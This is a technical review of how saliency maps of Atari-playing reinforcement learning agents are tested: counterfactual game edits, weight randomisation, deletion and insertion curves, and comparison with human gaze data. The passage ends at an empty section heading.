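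An object map shows how much the Q-value depends on the score, but not how the score affects which action the agent chooses. Suppose an agent gives turning left a Q-value of 1 and turning right a Q-value of 0 when the score is even, and the reverse when it is odd. Suppose also that both Q-values are 0 when the score is painted over. Painting over the score then lowers the chosen action's Q-value by 1 whatever the score is, so the score is equally bright on the map in every frame. Yet changing the score from 10 to 11 makes the agent turn right instead of left.

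The score could be a useful guide because so little in Amidar varies. Tosch and colleagues observed that the enemies move in fixed loops, probably read from a table, and don't respond to the player. The score only rises as the player covers the board, so it roughly indicates how far the game has progressed. The timer helped Song and colleagues' Sonic agents in a similar way.

### The enemies in Amidar

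While watching the maps, Atrey and colleagues thought that enemies became brighter as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers recorded the brightness of five enemies and their distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical) over 1,000 frames. Then they moved the salient enemies closer and farther away and measured the brightness again.

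The table shows the correlation between distance and brightness. A negative number means that an enemy was brighter when it was close.

| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, normal play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
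| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

For the object maps in normal play, two of the five slopes are significant, although Atrey and colleagues write that there is clearly no correlation. The two slopes have opposite signs. Enemy 4 was brighter when it was close, and enemy 3 was brighter when it was far away. The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 looks like a misprint, because over 1,000 frames it could not have the published p-value of 0.35. A correlation of −0.0298 would have almost exactly that p-value. These results still do not support the idea that closeness makes enemies brighter in general.

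The blur maps are less favourable to the paper's conclusion, because they weakly support a viewer's impression that nearby enemies light up. In normal play, all five enemies were brighter when they were close. The correlations were highly significant but weak, with distance accounting for about 4% to 10% of the variation in brightness. The gradient maps showed an even weaker tendency in the same direction, significant for four of the five enemies.

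The blur itself might explain the tendency. A blurred spot centred on an enemy near the player also blurs the player, which is nearly always important to the network. The enemy would then look brighter on the map without mattering more to the agent.

When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship almost disappeared. The only significant result was for enemy 1 in the blur maps, again in the expected direction. This is evidence against a strong effect, but the samples were small. For enemies 2 to 5 in the object maps, the published correlations and p-values imply roughly 110 to 150 observations each. With that many observations, a true correlation of −0.2 would produce a significant result only about 60% of the time. The gradient results for moved enemies don't help, because the table gives 0 for every slope, correlation and p-value. A correlation of 0 cannot have a p-value of 0,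 so the calculation probably failed.

Because each enemy follows a fixed loop, it is at a particular place at a particular moment, so moving it next to the player may create a state the agent could never have reached. The agent might respond strangely to the displaced enemy even if it uses enemy positions in normal play.

Tosch and colleagues tested directly whether an agent trained by the same method, A2C, avoided enemies. The enemies followed either their usual loops or one of three other rules: a different regular movement, random turns, or chasing the player on sight. When the enemies started close by, the agent did surprisingly well, but only because it used its jump button, which lets the player pass them. Without the button, the player died quickly under every rule except the usual loops. Tosch and colleagues took this as a sign that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than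 they had learned to avoid enemies. This undermines the claim that the agents learned avoidance, regardless of what the saliency maps show.

### What the three tests establish

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one, and that people can't trust them to reflect causal relationships between semantic concepts and behaviour. This is sound advice, because when a map suggests that the score matters, only an experiment can show what changing the score does.

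The evidence is weaker against the maps themselves. A semantic concept, such as "tunnel" or "nearby enemy", comes from a person's description of the game. The network may divide the screen up differently, as Atrey and colleagues acknowledge, and then even a faithful map won't match that description. The tests in Breakout and Amidar mostly compare the map with what the output would depend on if the agent understood the game as people do, so they can't establish that the map is unfaithful.

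Even if the bright patch had followed the tunnel to the other side of the screen, that wouldn't have proved much, because the agent might have been responding to any gap in the bricks without aiming at anything. To confirm that the agent aims at the tunnel, researchers would also need to check whether the paddle sends the ball towards it, which is the B in the template.

These three tests don't show how often claims drawn from saliency maps are wrong. Atrey and colleagues chose their hypotheses by looking for atypical, interesting or popular patterns, and they used two games in which very little varies. They call their choice of model arbitrary, since their main interest was the method. Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout agent had a recurrent memory and Atrey and colleagues' agent did not, so the result doesn't settle what the earlier agent was doing. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated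 edits wouldn't work well on a recurrent agent, because its memory may retain what was on the screen before.

### Later tests

Researchers have continued to interpret saliency maps without testing them. In the helicopter game ChopperCommand, *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) hides the minimap, the score and the remaining lives, and presents a saliency map of an agent playing without them. The map highlights only nearby opponents, and the paper calls the agent's policy "spontaneous". But with the minimap hidden, the screen shows little sign of distant opponents for any saliency map to highlight. The highlight would look the same whether the agent had adopted a new strategy or was following its old one with less information.

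Changing the game has become much easier. The makers of the original Atari games never published the source code, so Blüml and colleagues edit the console's memory while the game runs. In Pong, their program reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the program keeps the opponent's paddle still by overwriting its vertical position with the previous value. Their collection has more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

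A lower score might only mean that a variation made the game harder, but Blüml and colleagues' results from human players help check this. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games tested and fell in two, slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Fatigue may explain part of the Ms. Pac-Man drop. Even IMPALA, which held up best among the ordinary networks, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

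These experiments measure scores, so they test the behaviour in Atrey and colleagues' template but not the map. Altering the environment does not seem to be the only way to expose an agent's shortcuts explicitly, although Blüml and colleagues argue that it is. A decision tree revealed the Pong shortcut before Delfosse and colleagues altered the game. They suggest that the agent may have learned the shortcut because the ball flickers on the screen, making the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide to the ball's height.

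*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) tests a claim on a larger scale, in a game where the agent collects items. From each of 10,000 episodes, the researchers took one observation a fifth of the way through and another four fifths of the way through, and swapped their inventories. They changed only the 12 inventory entries and left the terrain, nearby creatures and the agent's health as they were. The claim consisted of two inequalities, and both held in 89.06% of the episodes, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.45% to 89.67%. In 100 episodes the two inventories were identical, so the swap changed nothing. Without those episodes, the figure is 89.96%.

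This experiment edits a list of items rather than a picture, so it doesn't test a saliency map. But a similar design would suit the Breakout tunnel. Researchers could mirror thousands of frames and report how often the highlight moved with the tunnel. They would still have to consider whether the edited states could occur in play, a question that also applies to an advanced inventory near the start of an episode.

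Changing the scene takes more work with real-world robots, so researchers often edit the input instead. *See like a Robot* (2026) compares a gradient map with the effect of masking parts of the input, which here gives spatial coordinates for each pixel. Masking the robot and the target object lowered success on eight pick-and-place tasks. Success stayed at 51.5% when the researchers moved the same mask to an irrelevant place, and at 52.5% when they masked the same number of scattered pixels. This rules out the possibility that any missing patch of that size would have lowered success as much. In Atrey and colleagues' terms, though, the masks are distortions, because no arrangement of objects on the table would produce them.

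*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) may offer a way to combine gradient maps with changes to the game. It rebuilds the console in software that can calculate how each pixel depends on the game's memory. The rebuilt versions exactly reproduce the screens and memory of a reference emulator in all 64 games they support. The drawing process F is therefore fully known, but the agent's network remains as opaque as before.

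In principle, the chain rule could join the two parts:

∂(output)/∂(state) = Σₚ ∂(output)/∂(pixel p) · ∂(pixel p)/∂(state), summed over all pixels.

The result would show how sensitive the agent's output is to, for example, an enemy's position, instead of to isolated pixels that never change alone. It would still be a measure of sensitivity, and an approximate one, because a console works in whole steps and has no true gradients. Maier and colleagues calculate the screen exactly but take the gradients from a smoothed version of the machine. So far they have demonstrated this from the joystick to the screen, without an agent's network attached.

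## Testing a map against the network it is meant to explain

The tests in Breakout and Amidar changed the game but not the network. An easier test keeps the frame the same, scrambles the network's weights and checks whether the map changes. If the map stays the same, its highlights can't reflect anything the agent learned, however odd or sensible they look.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of this kind for image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and made a new map after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so a method that produces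 the same maps for it as for a properly trained network doesn't explain how images relate to labels.

They compared the maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and by two measures of visual structure. The methods fell into three groups when the weights became random:

| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
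|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed substantially |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The signs became unrelated to the original, but the picture looked much the same |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed |

The middle row can mislead anyone who judges maps by eye. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had lost their trained weights. A display that shows only the size of each score hides the change of sign, which was the main evidence that the network was different.

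The outline remains visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the input, which leaves black pixels dark. In a game with a black background, the map will highlight the paddle, the ball and the score digits even if the gradient is pure noise.

### Maps that trace edges

Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. At each rectifier, the ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient if the unit is inactive. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues (2018) found that under certain conditions this procedure gives the same result for trained and random weights, and that it seems to reconstruct part of the input image. A partial copy of the frame can include the scenery.

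Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, and the two looked strikingly similar. To see how a network can produce edges without having learned anything, they analysed one with a single convolutional layer whose rectified outputs are added together. In that network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the units around it are active. The units in a uniform area are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some units switch on or off, which changes the gradient.

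A one-dimensional version with arbitrary weights shows the effect. Let the output be

Σᵢ max(0, −0.5·xᵢ₋₁ + 0.2·xᵢ + 0.6·xᵢ₊₁),

and let the image be a row of eight pixels, four with brightness 5 followed by four with brightness 1. The two units at the boundary are inactive and all the other interior units are active. Away from the ends of the row, the gradients are:

| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
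|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size of gradient | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The map is brightest around the edge, although nobody trained the network to find edges. Score digits, maze walls and skylines are full of edges, so a method that behaves this way would highlight them for any agent. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, and the plain gradient passed their test on those networks. A gradient map that looks like an edge map is therefore worth testing, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the map is wrong.

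### The same test on game-playing agents

Sixt and colleagues (2020) ran the randomisation test on several versions of relevance propagation and found that some barely depended on the network's parameters. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, then ran the same test on agents that play Pac-Man. In the fully connected layers, their version of relevance propagation divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. In most of the convolutional layers, it passes all the relevance to the input that contributes most.

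Across 1,000 frames, the maps changed as the researchers randomized the network's weights, but the fully connected layers had too little influence on the maps. The researchers concluded that the maps can't properly separate one action from another.

Repeated sharing of relevance between neurons can make the maps for different actions almost the same. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one. For "go left", all the relevance starts on the left, and the split after one, two and three layers is 60:40, 52:48 and 50.4:49.6. For "go right", it all starts on the right, and the figures are reversed. The two maps are therefore almost the same after three layers. None of the shares is negative, so no later layer can restore the difference.

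Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, extended the test to perturbation maps. They trained agents on Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and used 1,000 frames from each game. Besides SARFA and the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, they tested three general methods:

- Occlusion slides a small square of one colour over the frame and records the chosen action's Q-value.
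- RISE covers the frame with many random masks and scores each pixel by the average Q-value when that pixel is visible.
- LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, deletes different combinations and fits a weighted sum to the results.

Occlusion, RISE and SARFA all depended on the trained weights. LIME did too by two of the three similarity measures. The third measure compares edges, and LIME's maps probably scored high on it because LIME's patches have the same borders whatever the network does.

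The blur maps were the exception, changing little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer turns the network's internal features into a choice of action. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. When Huber and colleagues kept the blur but measured only the chosen action's value, the maps became much more sensitive to the output layer.

The blur formula suggests why. If a blur changes the last hidden layer by Δh and the output layer has weights W, the score is ½‖W·Δh‖². For random, independent weights, the average score is proportional to ‖Δh‖², so one random output layer gives roughly the same pattern as another. The map mostly shows how much the blur changed the hidden layer. A patch of scenery can be bright because blurring it changes hidden features that the output layer does not use.

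Puri and colleagues criticised the formula for mixing all the actions together, and Huber and colleagues describe their result as the first computational evidence for that criticism. The result may not apply fully to the original blur maps, because those explained actor-critic agents. The agents Huber and colleagues tested output Q-values, which all contain the state value.

The SARFA result is also in doubt, because the formula in the benchmark's appendix has the divergence D where Puri and colleagues have 1/(1 + D). The printed formula would give higher scores to pixels that disturb the other actions, and the knight in the earlier chess example would score zero. If the program follows the printed formula, the benchmark tested a method other than SARFA.

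### Objections to the randomisation test

A faithful map might look the same for a trained network and a random one. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, both networks may respond to the object because nothing else is there. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld show that the result of the test depends on the images. They made pictures with two objects, a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label, and they differed visibly from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

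This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't show that the method is reliable for every image. The test is more informative on Atari screens than on a photograph of a single bird, because Atari screens usually contain several separate objects.

Binder and colleagues (2023) raised two further objections. First, an uninformative map can pass the test perfectly if a program draws it as fresh random noise for each network, because it then changes completely every time. Second, randomising the upper layers first leaves the activations below them intact, and a neuron with a large activation will probably still contribute strongly to the output through random weights. A faithful map should then change only partly, so a bigger change doesn't mean a better method.

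The test is still useful for rejecting a map. If randomizing the output layer leaves the map of a decision unchanged, the map can't explain why the agent preferred one action over another. If the map changes, that shows only that it depends on the weights in some way.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers usually check whether a map ranks the right pixels highly by changing the image. A deletion test replaces pixels step by step, starting with those that are brightest on the map, and the network's average output over all the steps should be low. An insertion test starts from an empty or scrambled image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high average is better.

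For example, suppose an Enduro agent's probability of braking is 0.1, plus 0.6 if at least one of two cars is visible, plus 0.2 if the mountains are visible. With everything on the screen it is 0.9. Three maps might rank the regions in these orders:

| Order, brightest first | Deletion curve | Average | Insertion curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains, left car, right car | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.55 |
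| Left car, right car, mountains | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Left car, mountains, right car | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.65 |

The third map scores best on insertion because it puts one car first and then adds something new, but it scores worst on deletion because the second car keeps the agent braking until the end.

Masking one region at a time would produce the first map. It highlights only the mountains, although the cars matter three times as much to this agent, because masking either car shows no effect while the other is still visible.

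Huber and colleagues ran insertion tests on their Atari agents, restoring 84 of the 7,056 pixels at each step. They started from a black frame or from random noise, and measured either the chosen action's Q-value, divided by its value for the real frame, or its advantage. These are the average scores for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

| What they measured | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
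|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, from black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, from black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, from noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, from noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

Occlusion did best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, but only on frames that started black, the color both methods had used to hide pixels when making their maps. When the researchers had SARFA use a blur instead, its advantage score rose from −0.74 to 1.12 on frames that started as noise and fell from 1.70 to 0.23 on frames that started black. The test therefore partly measures whether it hides pixels in the same way as the method that made the map.

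In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps scored highest for the advantage from noise among the methods in the main comparison. They led by only 0.02, and scores varied by much more than that from frame to frame, so this is only weak evidence against the other maps. However, this version of the test also gave no evidence in favor of any of the maps.

The Q-value of 3.08 is suspicious for another reason. A fully restored frame scores exactly 1 after the division. If the published score is an average over the steps, as its size suggests, the agent valued partly restored frames about three times as highly as the real one. A map can then score well by producing frames that the agent overvalues, which has little to do with why the agent acted.

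None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the game score, while maps from all the other methods regularly did. Those highlights probably reflect the state value, so it would help to measure the advantage separately when testing whether an agent uses the score to choose actions.

### The choice of replacement

The same difficulty appears in medical images. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested maps of a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They replaced patches with black, with white or with the darkest value in the scan, and also used attention masking, which removes a patch from the network's attention calculations without painting over it. Some of the average deletion scores were as follows, with lower scores being better:

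| Method | Black | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random order when the test used black patches, but clearly better when it used attention masking. Black patches apparently disrupted the network so much that their order hardly mattered.

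The same two methods lead with every replacement, and their confidence intervals overlap. Lower down the list, the ranking depends strongly on the replacement, as Poolpol and colleagues say of the ranking as a whole. Their paper also gives two deletion scores for another method, GMAR, 0.412 and 0.445, under what appears to be the same attention masking. The network was right for only 57% of the test scans. This doesn't invalidate a test of faithfulness, but a better network might give a different ranking.

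They also averaged Grad-CAM maps over all three diagnoses, and the deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. Much of the method's success came from explaining the particular class that the test measured. A map of an agent's state value could likewise fail a test based on the agent's chosen action and still be a good map of the value.

Attention masking avoids unnatural colours, but it only works on networks that process patches with attention. The convolutional agents in most Atari studies have no equivalent mechanism.

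### A high score by another route

A map with a high insertion score can still mislead readers about the original decision. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, built maps by searching for the order of pixels that gives the highest insertion score. The maps looked like scattered fragments, yet on ResNet50, an image classifier, they scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM.

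To find out how the network was reaching its answer, the researchers first identified the internal channels that supported its prediction for the intact image. They switched channels off one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the probability had fallen below half. Then they repeated the insertion test with those channels still off and calculated

ρ = insertion score without the channels / normal insertion score.

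If the restored pixels work through the original channels, ρ should be low. It was between 0.38 and 0.46 for the ordinary maps in the main comparison, and 0.82 for the optimised ones. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed the scores. The pixels in the optimised maps produced the right answer through a different part of the network.

Zhang and McMillan also ran the optimisation on completely black images. It still found masks that made ResNet50 predict the requested class for 97.1% of the targets. Because the images contained no evidence for any class, the masks must have created it.

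These maps were deliberately optimised to exploit the insertion score, and the ordinary methods showed much less of the problem. The optimised maps also did badly on deletion, so running both tests would have raised suspicion. But the result shows a risk in choosing a map's settings by its insertion score. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings across their methods and kept the ones that scored well. Changing a patch size gives far less freedom than choosing every pixel, but the selection still favours maps that do well on the test.

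### Criteria that prefer opposite maps

Better experiments won't remove all of the disagreement, because the tests measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare three criteria in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Sufficiency is how much the output falls when only the highlighted part remains, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls when the highlighted part is removed, so a large fall is good. Infidelity is the average squared error when using the map's scores to predict the effect of a change to the input.

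In the Enduro example, compare a map that highlights only the left car with one that highlights only the mountains:

| Highlighted region | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Left car | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Mountains | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |

A map that highlights the car scores better on sufficiency, while one that highlights the mountains scores better on comprehensiveness. If regions are removed one at a time, a map that gives the mountains 0.2 and both cars 0 has an infidelity of zero, the best possible score, even though it looks wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that any two of these criteria can rank maps in opposite orders.

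They conclude that "faithful" leaves several choices open, including which altered inputs to compare and how to combine the results, and that people have to justify these choices by the purpose of the explanation. This seems right, provided that people choose before looking at the scores. For example, a developer who plans to remove the mountains from the game needs to know what removing them does, while someone asking what was enough to make the agent brake needs a test of sufficiency.

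### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to deal with unnatural images by removing the highlighted pixels from the data and retraining the network. The retrained network has learned from images with gaps, so a drop in its performance is more likely to come from lost information. Poolpol and colleagues report that several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings in this test.

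Retraining, however, produces a different network. If the original agent relies on the left car and a map correctly highlights it, the retrained agent may learn to rely on the right one instead. Its score then stays high, which makes the correct map look wrong. The test shows whether the highlighted pixels contained information that nothing else could replace, not whether the original agent used them.

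Retraining agents also takes a lot of computation. Testing five methods at five levels of removal, with five training runs for each combination to allow for chance, would require 125 full training runs. An agent that plays differently after retraining also visits different parts of the game, so the comparison no longer uses the same frames.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that, if the class of possible networks is rich enough, saliency methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether the output would rise or fall after a small change to a feature. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for a baseline. It is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Integrated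 gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

A single pixel is enough to see the problem. Let c be the darkness of a car, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1, and compare two networks:

f(c) = c  and  g(c) = min(3c, 4 − 3c).

Both f and g output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the current image, so every complete method gives the car a score of 1 in both cases. But making the car slightly lighter lowers f and raises g, so nobody could tell from the score whether that change will raise or lower the output.

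*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about statistical controls, summarises the result as showing that no attribution method meets intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. The theorem is narrower than that. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete and gives the correct slopes here, 1 and −3. The theorem also doesn't establish how often trained agents behave like g, and it doesn't rule out the direct test of making the car lighter and running the network again.

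### Scrambled networks as a control group

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that explanations of neural networks need a similar safeguard against chance findings. It recommends that researchers run the whole analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism they claim to have found, and report how often the analysis finds it anyway.

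If T measures how well an explanation fits, and B scrambled networks provide the comparison, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of scrambled networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

To test whether an agent relies on the score display, someone could measure the share of the map's brightness that falls on it. If the trained agent's share is higher than that of all 20 scrambled copies, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy equals it, p = 2/21, or about 0.095. This comparison would detect a method that highlights digits because they have edges. Someone who tests many regions this way also has to correct for the number of regions, a step the salmon study left out.

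The paper's experiments use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive better than chance, but none performed significantly differently from probes on randomly initialised copies of the model. The paper doesn't report the same experiment for saliency maps.

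Randomizing a network's weights takes little compute, but it is a weak control for an agent because training changes almost everything about how the network responds. A trained agent's map may differ from the maps made with random weights and still not explain the score correctly. The hint-pixel experiment had a better control group because its control agents had also learned to play, but that kind of comparison requires training new agents.

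### Telling an odd agent from a bad map

The tests differ in what they can establish and in what they cost:

| Test | What it can establish | Cost for an Atari agent |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | The map ignores part of the network | About 5 hours for 1,000 frames, at 3 seconds per map |
| Delete or insert pixels | One ranking beats another for a given replacement | 85 runs of the network per frame and ranking, with steps of 84 pixels |
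| Remove pixels and retrain | The pixels held information that other pixels can't replace | Many full trainings |
| Change one region in the game | This agent's output depends on that region | A game that researchers can edit, and enough frames to measure the effect |

Only the last test can show which of the two explanations is right for a particular bright patch. If the mountains are bright, researchers can change the skyline in the game and compare the action probabilities in the same frames, with the same controls as in the earlier tests for the size of the edit and for substitute cues. If the probabilities change, the agent uses the mountains, and if they don't, the map is a poor guide to the agent's decision in those frames. To test a value map, researchers have to measure the state value instead of the action probabilities.

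Randomising the output layer is a sensible first test because it takes little work and can rule out a map as an explanation of the decision before anyone edits the game. If the map passes, the bright patch is worth testing in edited frames. The agent's response to those frames is better evidence of whether the patch affects its decisions than another map would be.

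## Comparing agents' maps with where people look

Editing a game to test one highlighted patch takes work, so researchers need a way to choose which patches and frames to test. They could compare the map with where a skilled player looks. Guo and colleagues measured how closely saliency maps of Atari agents match human gaze, and used the mismatches to suggest why the agents fail.

### Recording the players' gaze

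The gaze data come from *Atari-HEAD*, for which Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded four amateur players over 117 hours of play in 20 games. The eye tracker took 1,000 readings a second, with an average error of less than 1% of the screen's size. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key. At the usual 60 frames a second, players react 250 to 300 milliseconds late, so their actions respond to an earlier frame than the one on screen. In one full-speed game of Freeway, a player was looking at a red car when a pink one hit the chicken.

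Pausing makes the gaze more deliberate, but it also lets players search the picture before they act. In Frostbite, one simple frame took a single glance and 217 milliseconds, while a complicated one took several glances and 1,158 milliseconds. An agent receives the whole picture at once, so it doesn't need to search.

Guo and colleagues needed human maps for the frames their agents reached, including bad situations that good players rarely get into. They therefore trained a network on the recordings to predict gaze. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.562 with real gaze on recordings it hadn't trained on. Most of the "human" maps in the study are predictions from this network.

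### Measuring the similarity

The agents learned six games with PPO. For each game, Guo and colleagues took 100 frames from a trained agent's play, made blur maps for five agents that differed only in their random seeds, and averaged the five maps.

Guo and colleagues left out gradient maps because they can highlight regions with no task-relevant objects. This makes the comparison easier to read, but it also means that they chose the method partly for its plausibility before measuring how human the maps looked. If an agent did depend on scenery, an accurate gradient map would highlight it, but by this reasoning the highlight would count against the method. The blur maps also have a weakness, since Huber and colleagues found that they hardly changed when the output layer was random.

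Guo and colleagues used two measures of similarity. The first is the ordinary correlation between the maps, which treats extra highlights and missing ones alike. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which SARFA also uses. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is here

KL = Σ Q · ln(Q / P), summed over all pixels,

where Q is the human map and P is the agent's. Lower values mean greater similarity. A pixel that nobody looks at has Q = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Guo and colleagues wanted this property because people can keep track of objects without looking at them, which psychologists call covert attention.

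The measure still penalises extra highlights indirectly, because each map must add up to 1. Suppose a player's gaze is split evenly between the ball and the paddle in Breakout. An agent's map with the same split has a KL of 0. A map spread evenly over the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score has a KL of 0.69, although it includes everything the player looked at. A map with 97% of its brightness on the ball and 1% on each of the others has a KL of 1.62. Adding the bricks and the score therefore raises the KL, but by less than almost leaving out the paddle does.

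### Similarity and the game score

The average correlation with the human maps rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. Untrained networks already reached more than half of the final figure, probably because they respond to visually striking objects, which people also look at. The final figure is low, but even the gaze predictor reached only 0.562, which suggests that 1 isn't a realistic target. Maps from agents with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.924 with each other, so the remaining difference from people isn't due to chance in a single training run.

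Guo and colleagues then compared similarity with the game score at ten points in training. Averaged over the five games in which the agents scored any points, the correlation was 0.813 for the first measure and 0.790 for the second. They conclude that small changes in similarity reliably predict changes in performance. That conclusion is too strong, because similarity and score both tend to rise during training, and anything that rises with training would also correlate with the score.

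They repeated the analysis with real fixations on frames from human play, measuring how much of the fixated area each agent's map covered. In Freeway, coverage still correlated with score at 0.88. In Frostbite, the correlation was −0.46, which could easily be chance with ten data points but does not support the claim.

Comparing finished agents avoids the problem that similarity and score both rise during training. Across models trained with several other algorithms, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.631, ranging from 0.298 in Frostbite to 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man. For this comparison, the researchers cropped out the score displays because agents that output Q-values highlight them. Cropping makes different kinds of agent easier to compare, but it also removes the kind of highlight that puzzles people.

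Another of their experiments helps explain such highlights. The researchers retrained the agents with different values of γ, the factor that makes later rewards count for less. The maps were most like human gaze at γ = 0.9. In Breakout, the agent's map at that value highlighted mainly the ball, but at γ = 0.9999 it highlighted the number of remaining lives. A reward 100 steps away keeps 0.003% of its value at γ = 0.9, 37% at the default of 0.99, and 99% at 0.9999, so remaining lives matter a great deal to an agent trained with the highest value. They matter to people too, but people can remember how many they have left and seldom look at the counter.

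A highlight on the lives counter may therefore be accurate and reasonable, but attending to such displays may also lower an agent's score. In Seaquest, agents with γ = 0.9 scored 15% more than agents with the default γ. The default agents' maps highlighted the oxygen gauge when an enemy was approaching. Guo and colleagues suggest that the gauge distracted these agents, but γ also changes what agents learn to maximise, so the higher score could have other causes.

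### Maps made just before a mistake

To study failures, Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. They left out Freeway, where the agents played almost perfectly. If the agent's map matched human gaze less closely in these frames than in ordinary ones, they inferred that the agent had missed an important object. If it matched more closely, they inferred that the agent had used the right objects but chosen a bad action.

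Similarity between the agents' maps and where people look rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest but fell in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which these agents never scored. One map from Montezuma's Revenge highlighted the bottom of a ladder instead of the player's character and a nearby enemy. One Ms. Pac-Man agent's map highlighted both its own character and a ghost, and the agent then ran into the ghost.

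The rise in Ms. Pac-Man could have a simpler explanation. Just before a ghost catches the player, the two are close together and little else on the screen is urgent, so human gaze and the agent's map could both concentrate on that spot whatever caused the mistake. It would be better to compare these frames with ones in which a ghost was equally close but the agent escaped.

The mismatches were more specific when the researchers used frames from late in human games, which the agents had never reached. The agents' maps became less similar to human attention in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where new objects appear. In one Frostbite frame, people looked around a polar bear, which was new to the agent. A reasonable guess is that the agent hadn't learned what the bear does, and adding a bear to an earlier level would test this.

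### Following the maps through training

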